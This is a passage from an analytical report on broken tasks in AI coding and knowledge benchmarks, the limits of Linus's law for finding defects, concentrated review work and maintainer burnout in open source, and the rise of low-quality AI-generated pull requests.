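OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks and aims to be longer and more realistic. It later audited this benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents then examined each task, ran its tests and looked at how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

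Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. By their judgement, 249 were broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had selected, so either count could be too low if the filter missed some broken tasks.

Many of the defects arise because the makers took problem descriptions and tests from the history of software projects. The original developers had often discussed a change at length, and they wrote tests for the particular fix they chose. A model given only the description may write a good fix but fail because it named a function differently. Other tests accept incomplete fixes.

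Models can pass broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least 10% of the benchmark must be broken tasks that these models passed. They probably passed some because the tests were weak, and they may have passed others by guessing requirements that the prompt left out. This makes it hard to correct the score by subtraction, or even to tell whether it is too high or too low.

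### Terminal-Bench: repairs and new scores

Terminal-Bench is closer to an open community project, because outside contributors write tasks for it, report problems and help with repairs. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, or 31%. In nine, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a website or a software package. Eight gave the model too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match the tests. For example, the instructions for one task were to write a database query for PostgreSQL, but the tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

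The download page for the Terminal-Bench dataset puts the number of changed tasks at 26, while Wang and colleagues count 22 in the proposed changes.

Repairing faulty tasks allows a better measurement than dropping them, because the same agents can attempt both versions. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on the original and repaired versions and found that scores rose by up to 12 percentage points after the repairs. The agents' order stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 means an identical order). Someone choosing the best agent would therefore have lost little by using the faulty version, but a 12-point error could easily put a model on the wrong side of a safety threshold.

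Many of the repairs began with reports from users. Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops language models, had published its own corrected version, and its work contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs. Unlike volunteers who read tasks before release, large users such as Z.AI have a reason to look for defects, because a faulty task can make their own models look worse, and they already have transcripts from running the benchmark.

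Terminal-Bench's maintainers now repair tasks routinely. Version 4.0 fixed another 19 tasks and removed eight, after contributors and senior reviewers had sorted the defect reports in public. A change in the first digit of the version number now means that scores from earlier versions are no longer comparable and users have to run their models again.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Auditors have found fewer errors in older exams. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, was for years the standard test of language models' knowledge. Wang and colleagues note that researchers who re-annotated it in 2024 found errors in 6.49% of its questions. Leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, so errors in the exam may account for many of the answers still marked wrong.

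The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as a much harder replacement. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers invited experts anywhere to submit questions and offered $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. A question qualified only if leading models failed to answer it. Subject experts then reviewed the qualifying questions in two rounds, but they didn't have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes.

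Requiring questions to stump the models let in flawed questions as well as hard ones. If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question qualifies. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions qualified. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong key and all of these qualified, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%. An ordinary error rate among contributors can therefore become a very high one among the questions that reach reviewers.

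After releasing Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers paid for reports of errors and had students solve samples of the questions. The bounty ended on 21 March 2025. Scale AI announced that the organisers had removed the correctly reported errors and finalised the exam at 2,500 questions.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, found that published literature contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

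The makers responded with their own checks. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the exam's answers overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, so much of the gap between the makers' figure and FutureHouse's may come from the counting rule. The makers also planned a continuously updated version, HLE-Rolling. They later issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis was using by October 2026.

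The most thorough outside check of HLE came from Alibaba. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), subject experts examined all 2,500 questions, and language models attempted each one several times as a cross-check. The experts accepted 668 questions unchanged. For each repairable question, two teams of experts each proposed a correction, and Alibaba's own experts chose between the two or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

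One correction was to a question about a technique in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each word. The task was to state how often the second model accepts a word if both are the same model. The answer key gave a rate below 100% because of tiny differences in how chips do the arithmetic, but in theory the rate is 100%.

Some revisions changed only the explanation that comes with the answer, which doesn't affect scores, so these numbers don't mean that only 27% of HLE is usable. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 percentage points on all the text questions and 38.04 on those where the experts had changed the question or the answer. If its score on the other text questions stayed about the same, roughly 26% of the text questions (9.95 / 38.04) had revisions that could affect scores.

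GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the corrected questions, which implies about 40% on the rest. This gap may exist because errors are easier to spot when models keep agreeing on a different answer, so more errors remain in questions that models can't solve. Alternatively, the experts may sometimes have given the models' answers too much weight, which would make the corrected scores somewhat too high.

### From defect rates to a shortage of reviewers

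The defect rates depend heavily on how defects are counted, and the table gives different counts for the same benchmarks. The rates alone therefore don't show how much review was missing or that benchmarks need more reviewers.

| Benchmark | Who checked | What they counted | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Wang and colleagues | Major issues, without transcripts | 4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Wang and colleagues | Major issues, without transcripts | 12% |
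| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI, AI agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 27% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI, five engineers per flagged task | Broken tasks | 34% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Wang and colleagues | Major issues, without transcripts | 6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal-Bench | Tasks repaired | 31% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Phan and colleagues | Answers that experts dispute | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Wang and colleagues | Major issues in a sample of 500 | 27% |
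| Humanity's Last Exam | Zhai and colleagues | Questions not accepted unchanged | 73% |

Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired five times as many tasks as Claude had found to have major issues. This is partly because Claude had no transcripts for that count, and a slightly short time limit is easy to miss when only reading the task. The maintainers also repaired tasks that were only somewhat unreliable.

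HLE has the best evidence that reviewing time was short. With one reviewer per question, reading 13,000 questions for five minutes each takes about 1,080 hours. At an hour each, it would take 13,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person. The five-minute limit therefore looks like a way to ration reviewers' time.

Alibaba's results suggest a shortage of expertise as well. Its researchers labelled each of the 689 uncertain questions with the kind of specialist needed to settle it. But some of these questions may have no agreed answer, in which case adding specialists would not help.

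A shortage of reviewers alone does not easily explain the defects in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI paid professionals to screen the benchmark, and they still missed faulty tests. Wang and colleagues suggest this is partly because experts take context for granted and don't notice when a task leaves it out. If so, a second expert from the same field may overlook the same gap. Auditors also have an advantage over the original reviewers, because they can study many attempts by capable models and use those models to search for flaws. OpenAI says such flaws are easier to detect now than even a short time ago, so a reviewer two years earlier may have been unable to find a defect that equally diligent engineers find today.

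Claude found major issues in only 5 of the 198 questions (2.5%) in GPQA Diamond, another set of very hard science questions, compared with 27% for HLE. GPQA Diamond includes only questions that two other experts both answered correctly. This is good evidence that experts catch more errors by solving a question without seeing the key than by reading the answer for a few minutes. It isn't proof, because GPQA's multiple-choice format leaves less room for ambiguity, and HLE's rule that models must answer a question incorrectly favored questions with wrong keys from the start.

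To measure the effect of review, researchers would need to know how many hours reviewers spent on each task and count its defects by one fixed standard. Few benchmarks publish those hours. Without them, a 30% defect rate could mean that reviewers had too little time, that they lacked the right knowledge or tools, or that the tasks broke after an adequate review.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of community authorship either. Contributors wrote the tasks for Terminal-Bench, prize-seekers wrote HLE, and SWE-Bench Pro's tasks came from existing software. At least one audit of each benchmark found a defect rate of roughly a quarter to a third, but the audits used different standards. Wang and colleagues used one standard throughout but don't break down their results by who wrote or reviewed the tasks. A fair test would take volunteers' and paid authors' tasks from the same benchmark,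 give them the same review, and have auditors look for defects without knowing who wrote what.

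## How much each additional reviewer finds

Linus's law is the best-known argument that an open project can deal with its defects by attracting more people. The programmer Eric Raymond named it after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system, and summarized it as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Raymond put it more carefully in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his essay on Linux, where he argued that if enough people test a program and help develop it, they will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

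The careful version makes separate claims about finding and fixing defects. Raymond first wrote only that every problem would be transparent to somebody. Torvalds objected that the person who understands and fixes a problem usually isn't the one who finds it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

Raymond argues that each new user runs the program in a different way and has different tools, which makes it more likely that somebody's tools suit a particular bug. He adds that people who look for bugs have to talk to a coordinating developer but hardly at all to each other, so a project can add more of them with little extra coordination. He also compares debugging to averaging the opinions of many observers, which tends to give a better estimate than asking one of them. This argument is weaker because a project needs only one person to notice a defect, and averaging doesn't correct a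 mistake that everyone makes.

Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006) points out that the careful version of Linus's law is about testers and developers and doesn't mention reading code, even though the word "eyeballs" suggests it. Users can find a bug just by running into it. Reading the code still matters for the quality of bug reports. Raymond (2002) explains, in a section of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* written three years after the original essay, that users who don't know the source code tend to report only surface symptoms.

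### A formula for independent reviewers

Suppose each of n reviewers has the same probability p of finding a particular defect, and one reviewer's success tells us nothing about another's. All of them miss the defect with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one finds it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.2, five reviewers have a 67% chance of finding the defect, and it takes 11 to reach 90%. If p is 0.02, five reviewers have about a 10% chance, and it takes about 114 to reach 90%. At four hours per review, 11 reviewers would spend 44 hours on a single eval, and 114 would spend 456. Forty-four hours is almost all the engineering time, probably per week, that Arcadia Impact expected to have for its whole library in autumn 2025.

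The nth reviewer raises the chance of finding the defect by p(1 − p)^(n−1). With p at 0.2, the first reviewer adds 20 percentage points, the fifth adds 8 and the eleventh adds 2. With p at 0.02, the first reviewer adds 2 points and the eleventh adds 1.6. The gain from each additional reviewer therefore shrinks more slowly for hard defects than for easy ones, but for hard defects it is small from the start.

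This can mislead a maintainer who is deciding when to stop. Suppose half of an artifact's defects are easy to find (p = 0.2) and half are hard (p = 0.02). The first nine reviewers will already have reported about 80% of the defects that the tenth finds. The maintainer could conclude that the artifact is nearly clean when 82% of the hard defects are still unreported.

### Reviewers with the same training

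The formula assumes that reviewers miss defects independently. Reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same defects, so each additional one finds fewer new defects than the formula predicts.

Suppose half of a biosecurity eval's defects are in its code and half are in its biology. A software engineer finds 40% of the code defects and none of the biology defects, or 20% of the total. The formula gives 36% for two independent reviewers who each find 20%. But two such engineers find only 32%, because both find only code defects. An engineer and a biologist with the opposite strengths find 40%, which is more than the formula gives.

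The gap between what a biologist adds and what another engineer adds grows with the number of engineers already on the team. Five engineers find 46% of the defects, and no number of engineers can find more than half. Adding a sixth engineer raises the share found by 1.6 percentage points, while adding a biologist instead raises it by 20.

| Reviewers | Independent, 20% each | All engineers, 20% each | Independent, 2% each |
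|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 10% |
| 11 | 91% | 50% | 20% |
| 114 | over 99% | 50% | 90% |

Software tools tend to miss the same flaws too. Researchers ran three static analysis tools, which search code for flaws without running it, on C and C++ programs with known vulnerabilities. All three tools missed the same 27% of the vulnerabilities and caught the same 41%. If each tool had caught half of the vulnerabilities independently of the others, both figures would have been 12.5%.

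### Two reviewers or four

In *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003), Robert Glass called Linus's law a fallacy. He argued that a piece of code has two to four useful reviewers and that any others find bugs at a much lower rate.

Glass's range fits research on code inspections, in which a small team reads a piece of code and then meets to agree on a list of defects. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested teams of one, two and four in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, so their experiment is a plausible source for his claim. They also mention older, uncontrolled data that showed no difference between teams of three, four and five, which could also be the source.

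The experiment ran for 18 months at Lucent Technologies, where developers were building a compiler for telephone switch software. The developers inspected each new unit of code, about 300 lines on average. For each of 88 inspections, the researchers randomly chose the size of the team and drew its members from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Choosing the size at random prevented the most difficult code from going to the largest teams. A second team also inspected some units.

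Two reviewers found as many defects per thousand lines as four, and a single reviewer found fewer. Four reviewers also took significantly more working hours than two.

This result doesn't fit the diminishing returns in the formula. Reviewers in teams of four each found about as much as reviewers in teams of two, and they rarely found the same defects, so four people should have found about twice as much as two. Porter and colleagues suggest that some of the advantage was lost in the meetings. Larger teams rejected more of the issues that their members brought, possibly including real defects, and their meetings didn't turn up more new ones. If that is right, the limit of two reviewers applies to meetings and may not apply to people who comment separately on a pull request.

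The experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit from larger teams. It mainly compared 26 inspections with two reviewers to 13 with four, and a typical unit yielded only three or four defects. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the researchers couldn't measure what share each team found. The developers also had similar backgrounds, so the experiment tested the effect of adding more of the same kind of reviewer, which is the case where the formula is most likely to overestimate the benefit.

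Extra reviewers also produce extra false reports. Only 13% of the issues that the Lucent developers noted while preparing for meetings were real defects. Most of the rest were false alarms or matters of style. In a hypothetical artifact with 50 defects, where each reviewer finds 20% of them and the same 13% of reports are real, each reviewer submits about 77 reports, of which ten are real. The first reviewer's ten defects are all new, but the eleventh reviewer finds only about one new defect, and someone has to triage that reviewer's other 76 reports.

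Researchers have also hired 30 developers to review a small web application that contained seven vulnerabilities of three common types. The researchers knew about the vulnerabilities in advance, so they could tell which ones each developer missed, which wasn't possible in the Lucent experiment. None of the 30 found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so choosing the reviewers who find the most may not reduce the work of triage.

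### Files that many people worked on

Project histories cover far more code than experiments can, and at first they seem to contradict Linus's law. In *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Meneely examined 10,454 files from one version of the Linux kernel. He counted how many developers had changed each file over 16 months and checked which files later needed a patch for a vulnerability.

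Files that nine or more developers had changed were about 15 times as likely to have a vulnerability as the others (44.4% compared with 2.9%). *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, by Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues, gives the figure as 16 times, citing Meneely's earlier work with Laurie Williams. But only about 60 files had that many developers, and they made up 9.5% of the vulnerable files, so checking only those files would have missed more than 90% of the vulnerable ones.

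The developers in these counts changed the code, and many of them may never have reviewed anyone else's changes. An extra author can introduce flaws as well as notice them. Meneely suggests that a file can suffer from "too many cooks in the kitchen" when its developers don't coordinate. Heavy editing is another explanation, because every change can introduce a mistake and the vulnerable files averaged 14.2 changes each, compared with 4.0 for the others.

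Another limitation is that the study counted a file as vulnerable only if somebody had found a vulnerability in it. If more people look at busy files, they will find more of the flaws there, as Linus's law predicts, and those files will look worse.

In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) studied 159,254 code reviews from Chromium, the open source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size.

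Files with more reviewers can end up with more flaws even though reviewers help, because complicated files attract more reviewers. Suppose each reviewer independently catches 20% of flaws. A complicated file with ten flaws gets five reviewers, who together catch 67% of them and leave 3.3 on average. A simple file with one flaw gets one reviewer, who leaves 0.8 on average. The complicated file ends up with about four times as many flaws, although its reviewers removed far more. Accounting for file size removes only part of this effect, because files of the same length can differ greatly in how risky they are and how often people change them.

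Meneely and colleagues also found that files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously worked on reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. This is more informative than the result on the number of reviewers, because confounding would probably bias it in the opposite direction. A project would normally send its riskiest files to people with security experience, which would make those reviewers look less effective.

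General experience doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares Chromium OS reviews that caught a vulnerability with reviews that missed one. Reviewers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss vulnerabilities, perhaps because they received the harder changes. Reviewers also missed more when a change involved many files or directories.

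Some reviewers know how to find security flaws but don't look for them unless prompted. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, of whom 105 worked on security-sensitive software. When asked what they focused on in code review, only nine mentioned security. When the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always considered it. They may have said this partly to look conscientious. But in a separate experiment, many developers who had missed a vulnerability found it after being warned that it was there, although 60 participants still couldn't.

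Prompting reviewers with what to look for can therefore greatly reduce the number needed. If a prompt raises p from 0.02 to 0.2, a project needs 11 reviewers instead of 114 for a 90% chance of finding the defect. A prompt doesn't help reviewers who wouldn't recognise the defect if they saw it.

### Who reports vulnerabilities

Alexopoulos and colleagues studied the people who find vulnerabilities, rather than those who write or review the code. They gathered 4,756 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in Linux, Mozilla's software (including the Firefox browser), the Apache web server and the programming language PHP. They matched these to 2,193 reporters, mostly individuals but also some teams and organisations.

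About 20% of the reporters made 80% of the reports, but the concentration varied between projects. At Mozilla, the most active 22% of reporters made 78% of the reports, about 13 times as many per person as the rest. At Apache, the most active 41% made 59% of the reports, only about twice as many per person.

Still, in a typical year, about half of the people who reported vulnerabilities in Linux or Mozilla's software were first-time reporters. The researchers conclude that projects depend both on a dedicated core and on many people who report only once or twice, which partly supports Raymond. However, the data don't include people who searched and found nothing, or the hours anyone spent. They can't show how much an additional reporter would find, or whether the core would have found the newcomers' vulnerabilities a little later. Bug bounties, which pay for reports, may bring in more people,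 but that doesn't show how much each person adds.

The most productive reporters were often specialists. Of the 18 people or groups with more than 20 reports on Linux, 13 concentrated on one category of vulnerability, three on memory errors and ten on security measures such as permissions and encryption. Alexopoulos and colleagues suspect that the memory specialists often use fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs until it crashes. The specialists in security measures probably look for flaws that don't cause crashes, which ordinary fuzzing can't detect.

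Only 83 of the more than 2,000 reporters reported vulnerabilities in more than one of the four projects. Most reporters had not contributed code to any of them, so a project's number of developers is a poor guide to how many people are looking for its vulnerabilities.

### Heartbleed

The number of users is also a poor guide to it. OpenSSL, an open source library that much of the web uses to encrypt connections, contained a flaw called Heartbleed from 2012 to 2014. The flaw was in a feature for checking that a connection is still alive. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send a single word, claim it was thousands of characters long, and receive the word followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

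Anyone could have read the faulty code during those two years. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, later said of such cases that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". In the formula, n is the number of people who examine the relevant lines with some chance of seeing the problem, which can be close to zero even for a library with millions of users.

Users couldn't make up for this by testing, because honest messages state their length correctly and the feature handled them normally. More readers might not have been enough either. The opinion piece *Review by many eyes does not always prevent buggy code* argues that few people are qualified to review security code such as cryptographic implementations, and that publishing code doesn't ensure they will review it.

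### Silent defects and scarce expertise in evals

Raymond's argument works best for evals when a defect causes a visible failure. If a target machine doesn't start or a software update breaks a dataset, the next person who runs the eval will probably notice. Different users have different computers and models, so a larger group will find more of these problems. Staff at UK AISI and CAISI found crashes and badly configured tools in Inspect Evals this way.

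Many other defects, like Heartbleed, cause no obvious failure. An eval with a wrong answer key still runs to the end and produces a plausible score. A thousand people can run it without any of them acting as a reviewer, unless they read the questions or the transcripts.

Companies such as Z.AI have a reason to track down silent defects that lower their models' scores. But on an eval of dangerous capabilities, a lower score makes a model look safer, so its developer has less reason to look for such defects. Finding them then depends more on outside evaluators and on developers who want an accurate result even when it is inconvenient.

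Expertise matters even more for evals than for ordinary software, because one eval can require several kinds. It may need a virologist to catch wrong answers in virology and an engineer to catch loopholes in the sandbox. Both may miss that the code treats ten attempts at one task as ten different tasks, an error that a statistician would probably check for first and that usually makes the result look more precise than it is.

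In these cases, choosing the right reviewer is far more effective than adding reviewers. Suppose a project has 20 volunteers, and only one of them, a biologist, can spot a particular wrong answer, with a 30% chance of doing so. If the project assigns three volunteers at random, the biologist is among them 15% of the time, so the chance of finding the error is 4.5%. If all 20 review the eval, the chance rises to 30%, but assigning the biologist alone achieves the same with a twentieth of the work.

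Raymond's claim about fixes also holds less well for evals. Almost any programmer can repair a scorer once someone reports that it rejects correct answers that contain a stray space. But other defects have no obvious fix, such as those in the Humanity's Last Exam questions that Alibaba's experts left unresolved.

A project can estimate how many defects its reviewers miss by having two of them work separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defects, so they probably found about half of all the defects, which would make the total about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. Porter and colleagues considered methods of this kind at Lucent but dropped them, partly because reviewers' lists often had nothing in common.

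Shared training can distort the estimate of how many defects remain. If an eval has 30 defects in its code and 30 in its biology, two engineers could find 25 of the code defects and none of the biology ones, then conclude that only five remain when the real number is 35. A more reliable test is to plant known defects in a copy of the eval and count how many the reviewers find, as long as a biologist plants some of them.

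## Why maintainers stop reviewing

A few people usually do most of the reviewing in an open project, often unpaid and alongside a job. The project can lose much of its review capacity when one of them changes jobs, has a child or tires of reviewing.

### A few people do most of the reviewing

*Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) found that 20% of the reviewers did 80% of the reviews in the open source projects it examined. Earlier research on six large projects, including Apache and Linux, found that the median reviewer took part in only two or three reviews a month.

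Suppose ten people do 100 reviews a month. The two busiest do 40 each, and the other eight average 2.5. If one of the busiest leaves, the project loses 40% of its capacity, and replacing it would take 16 people reviewing at the other eight's average rate. Waiting times can grow by more than 40%, because they depend on the team's spare hours.

Writing code is similarly concentrated. In 2022, the Linux Foundation reported that 136 developers had written more than 80% of the lines added to the 50 most used packages in one dataset, or fewer than three developers per package. According to DEVOPSdigest's *Insights into Open Source Software Usage and Security*, a later edition of the same research found that one developer had written more than 80% of the commits (saved changes) in 17% of the top 50 projects outside npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Someone who wrote nearly all of a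 package is often the only person who can judge a change to it, though these figures don't measure review.

A long list of contributors can hide how little many of them contribute. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors but wrote less than 2% of the commits.

Projects can also assign reviewing formally by naming owners for particular files, whom GitHub then automatically asks to review changes. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) covers 645 popular projects that use this feature. In the year after a project named its owners, the owners reviewed and approved more per pull request, while the people who had written most of the code reviewed less. So naming owners probably shifts much of the work from the main code writers to the owners and adds fewer hours of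 review than it seems to.

### What maintainers report about quitting

Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of business customers, ran the best-known surveys of why maintainers stop. Grams reports in *Almost half of maintainers feel underappreciated and like the work is thankless* that 60% of the more than 400 maintainers who responded in mid-2024 had quit or considered quitting maintenance work. The two earlier surveys found 59% and 58%.

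Quitting here can mean leaving a single project at any point in a career. In the late 2022 survey, 22% of maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. People sometimes cite the 2024 figure as the share who considered leaving open source altogether, which is a much stronger claim.

Grams's *Maintainer burnout is real* gives the reasons from the 2022 survey. Of the 58% of maintainers who had quit or considered quitting, 54% cited other priorities in their life and work, 51% had lost interest, 44% were experiencing burnout, and 38% said the pay wasn't enough to make it worthwhile. Respondents could choose several reasons. About a quarter of all respondents (44% of 58%) gave burnout as a reason.

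Grams reports in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* that 60% of maintainers in the 2024 survey described themselves as unpaid hobbyists. That includes 44% who would appreciate payment and 16% who don't want any. Another 24% earned some of their income from maintenance, and 12% earned most or all of it that way.

Among the unpaid maintainers, 61% had no co-maintainer, compared with 26% of the paid ones. Version 1.0 of SLSA, a set of standards for protecting software from tampering, dropped mandatory two-person review because projects with only one maintainer can't meet that requirement. Pay may help a project attract more maintainers, but Grams points out that larger projects may also find it easier to raise money.

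In a survey for Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which finances open source infrastructure, 33% of the 536 respondents were unpaid and wanted payment, while about 30% earned something but too little to live on (Swillus, 2024, *What open source maintainers shared with us*). Only 31% worked alone, whereas Tidelift's figures imply that nearly half of its respondents did. Both organisations paid maintainers or planned to, so people who hoped for money had an extra reason to answer.

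The answers a survey offers also affect its results. The share of Tidelift's respondents who disliked the stress of maintenance fell from 54% in the second survey to 43% in the third. Tidelift had just added the option of calling the work thankless, which 48% chose. Grams thinks the new option explains the drop, and he is probably right, because the share who disliked the stress was 45% the last time both options were available.

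None of these surveys can count maintainers who have already left and no longer answer questions about open source. Suppose 300 of 1,000 maintainers burn out and 100 of those leave. If everyone who remains answered a survey, 22% of respondents would be burned out. If burned-out maintainers responded half as often as the others, the figure would be 12.5%. But people with complaints may also be more likely to respond, so the surveys could either understate or overstate burnout.

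A project that falls behind on reviews may drive away some of the people who could later have helped review. Rahman and colleagues describe a survey by Steinmacher and others of people whose pull requests were never accepted. About 30% said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again. Another study found that contributors sometimes abandon pull requests because nobody responds to them.

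### Burnout or loss of purpose

Burnout has a narrower meaning in psychology than in everyday speech. The World Health Organization describes it as a syndrome caused by chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. *BurnRiSc* (Sanko, Tian and Guizani, 2026) explains the two main questionnaires for measuring it. The Maslach Burnout Inventory covers emotional exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of accomplishment. The Oldenburg Burnout Inventory covers exhaustion and disengagement, and averages the two. Tidelift's respondents ticked a box marked burnout, so their answers aren't comparable with scores on either questionnaire.

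In *Burnout in Open Source*, the psychologist Miranda Heath looked for the causes of burnout in developers' own accounts. Heath explains that the risk rises when work demands more energy than the available resources can replenish. Many developers do a full day's paid work and then work a second shift on their project. Some feel that companies profit from their labour without paying or even thanking them. Users can also be insulting, and conscientious maintainers feel guilty about requests they leave unanswered.

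Heath also found that maintainers missed the creative part of programming. People will do dull work for money or recognition and interesting work for its own sake, but reviewing is often dull, unpaid and unrecognized. At the 2026 FOSDEM conference, Heath argued that AI coding makes this worse, because machines do the creative part and people are left to look for errors in code that looks competent.

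Heath's evidence is better suited to explaining burnout than to measuring how common it is. She analysed 57 articles, discussions and other community materials and spoke to seven developers, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away* (eight, according to her talk). Most of the materials came from white men. People who write about burnout have usually experienced it or worried about it, so their accounts can't show how many other maintainers stopped for ordinary reasons. The software company Sentry funded the work through a campaign that asks businesses to pay maintainers, and the study's first recommendation is to pay them.

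One objection is that much of what people call burnout is really a loss of purpose. A maintainer may have plenty of energy but no longer see why the project deserves it. Tidelift's results offer some support, since more people cited other priorities and loss of interest than cited burnout. The remedies differ, because a month off may help an exhausted maintainer but won't do much for one who has stopped caring about the project.

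The objection is hard to test because burnout and loss of interest overlap. Disengagement is half of what the Oldenburg questionnaire measures, so losing interest can be a symptom of burnout as well as an alternative explanation. A single survey can't show whether exhaustion or loss of interest came first.

Sanko and colleagues looked for signs of burnout in public GitHub activity. They computed 14 signals, such as work at unusual hours, fewer commits and flatter language, and compared each person with their own past. Ten of the 68 people studied had publicly disclosed burnout. For six of them, the combined score had stayed high for a time between 6 and 15 months before the disclosure.

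This is an early result from a very small sample, and the researchers fitted the weights of the 14 signals to labelled cases that included only ten disclosures. The number of commits was also one of the most influential signals, and it will fall when a healthy person takes up another hobby, so the method may not separate burnout from lost interest either. But it can cover people who would never answer a survey, including those who have already left.

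### When submissions become cheap

Writing a plausible contribution used to take enough effort to discourage people who knew little about a project. AI has removed most of that effort, but someone still has to decide whether the result is correct and worth maintaining.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared activity in 294 widely used projects in 2025 with a projection from a statistical model fitted to weekly activity in 2023 and 2024. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than projected, and the share merged was about 1% below the projection.

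Among pull requests from people who submitted only once to a project, the share merged fell from roughly half to about 40%, which was 18% below the projection. These contributors submitted only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, and returning contributors submitted the rest.

An extra 520 pull requests a week across 294 projects is fewer than two per project. That is a small increase for what the paper's title calls a denial-of-service attack, but it can cause long delays when a team is already close to its limit. If a team has 45 hours of capacity and 40 hours of incoming work, a 6.8% increase in work cuts its spare time from five hours to 2.3, which more than doubles the mean delay.

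Afroz and colleagues didn't identify which pull requests AI had written. They attribute the change to AI because of its timing, and they had no comparison group of projects without AI contributions. A weak job market could also have led more people to pad their résumés, as some maintainers they quote suspected. A test with a false starting date in January 2024 found no significant effect on pull requests, so the model doesn't produce such changes every year.

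*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) counted pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated work. It searched titles and labels in 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 such pull requests in 76 of them. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, and stayed above 320 in June and July.

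Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6%. This rate is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, because maintainers mostly apply the label to work they have decided to reject. The total is a minimum, since many projects close such pull requests without using any of the search terms. Some of the increase may be due to the term's growing popularity.

Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running and training language models, had the most marked pull requests, with 454. Of these projects, it is the closest to the software that evals depend on. Half of the rejected pull requests across all projects were closed within about six hours, but this is time in the queue and doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading them. In 439 cases the maintainers gave no reason. Raskin and colleagues suggest fatigue as one explanation, but 339 of those cases came from two projects,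 whose teams may have a policy of not replying.

Maintainers may not be able to reject a bad eval as quickly as a bad software patch. They can dismiss a pull request in minutes if the software no longer builds or the author shows no sign of having tested the change. But finding a faulty scorer takes as much transcript reading in an AI-written eval as in one written by a person.

AI-written code may also take longer to review. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In their own survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most reviewers didn't object to AI itself. They would review a change if it was limited in scope and the contributor could explain it, had tested it properly, answered questions and would maintain it. When any of this was missing, reviewers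 had to supply it themselves.
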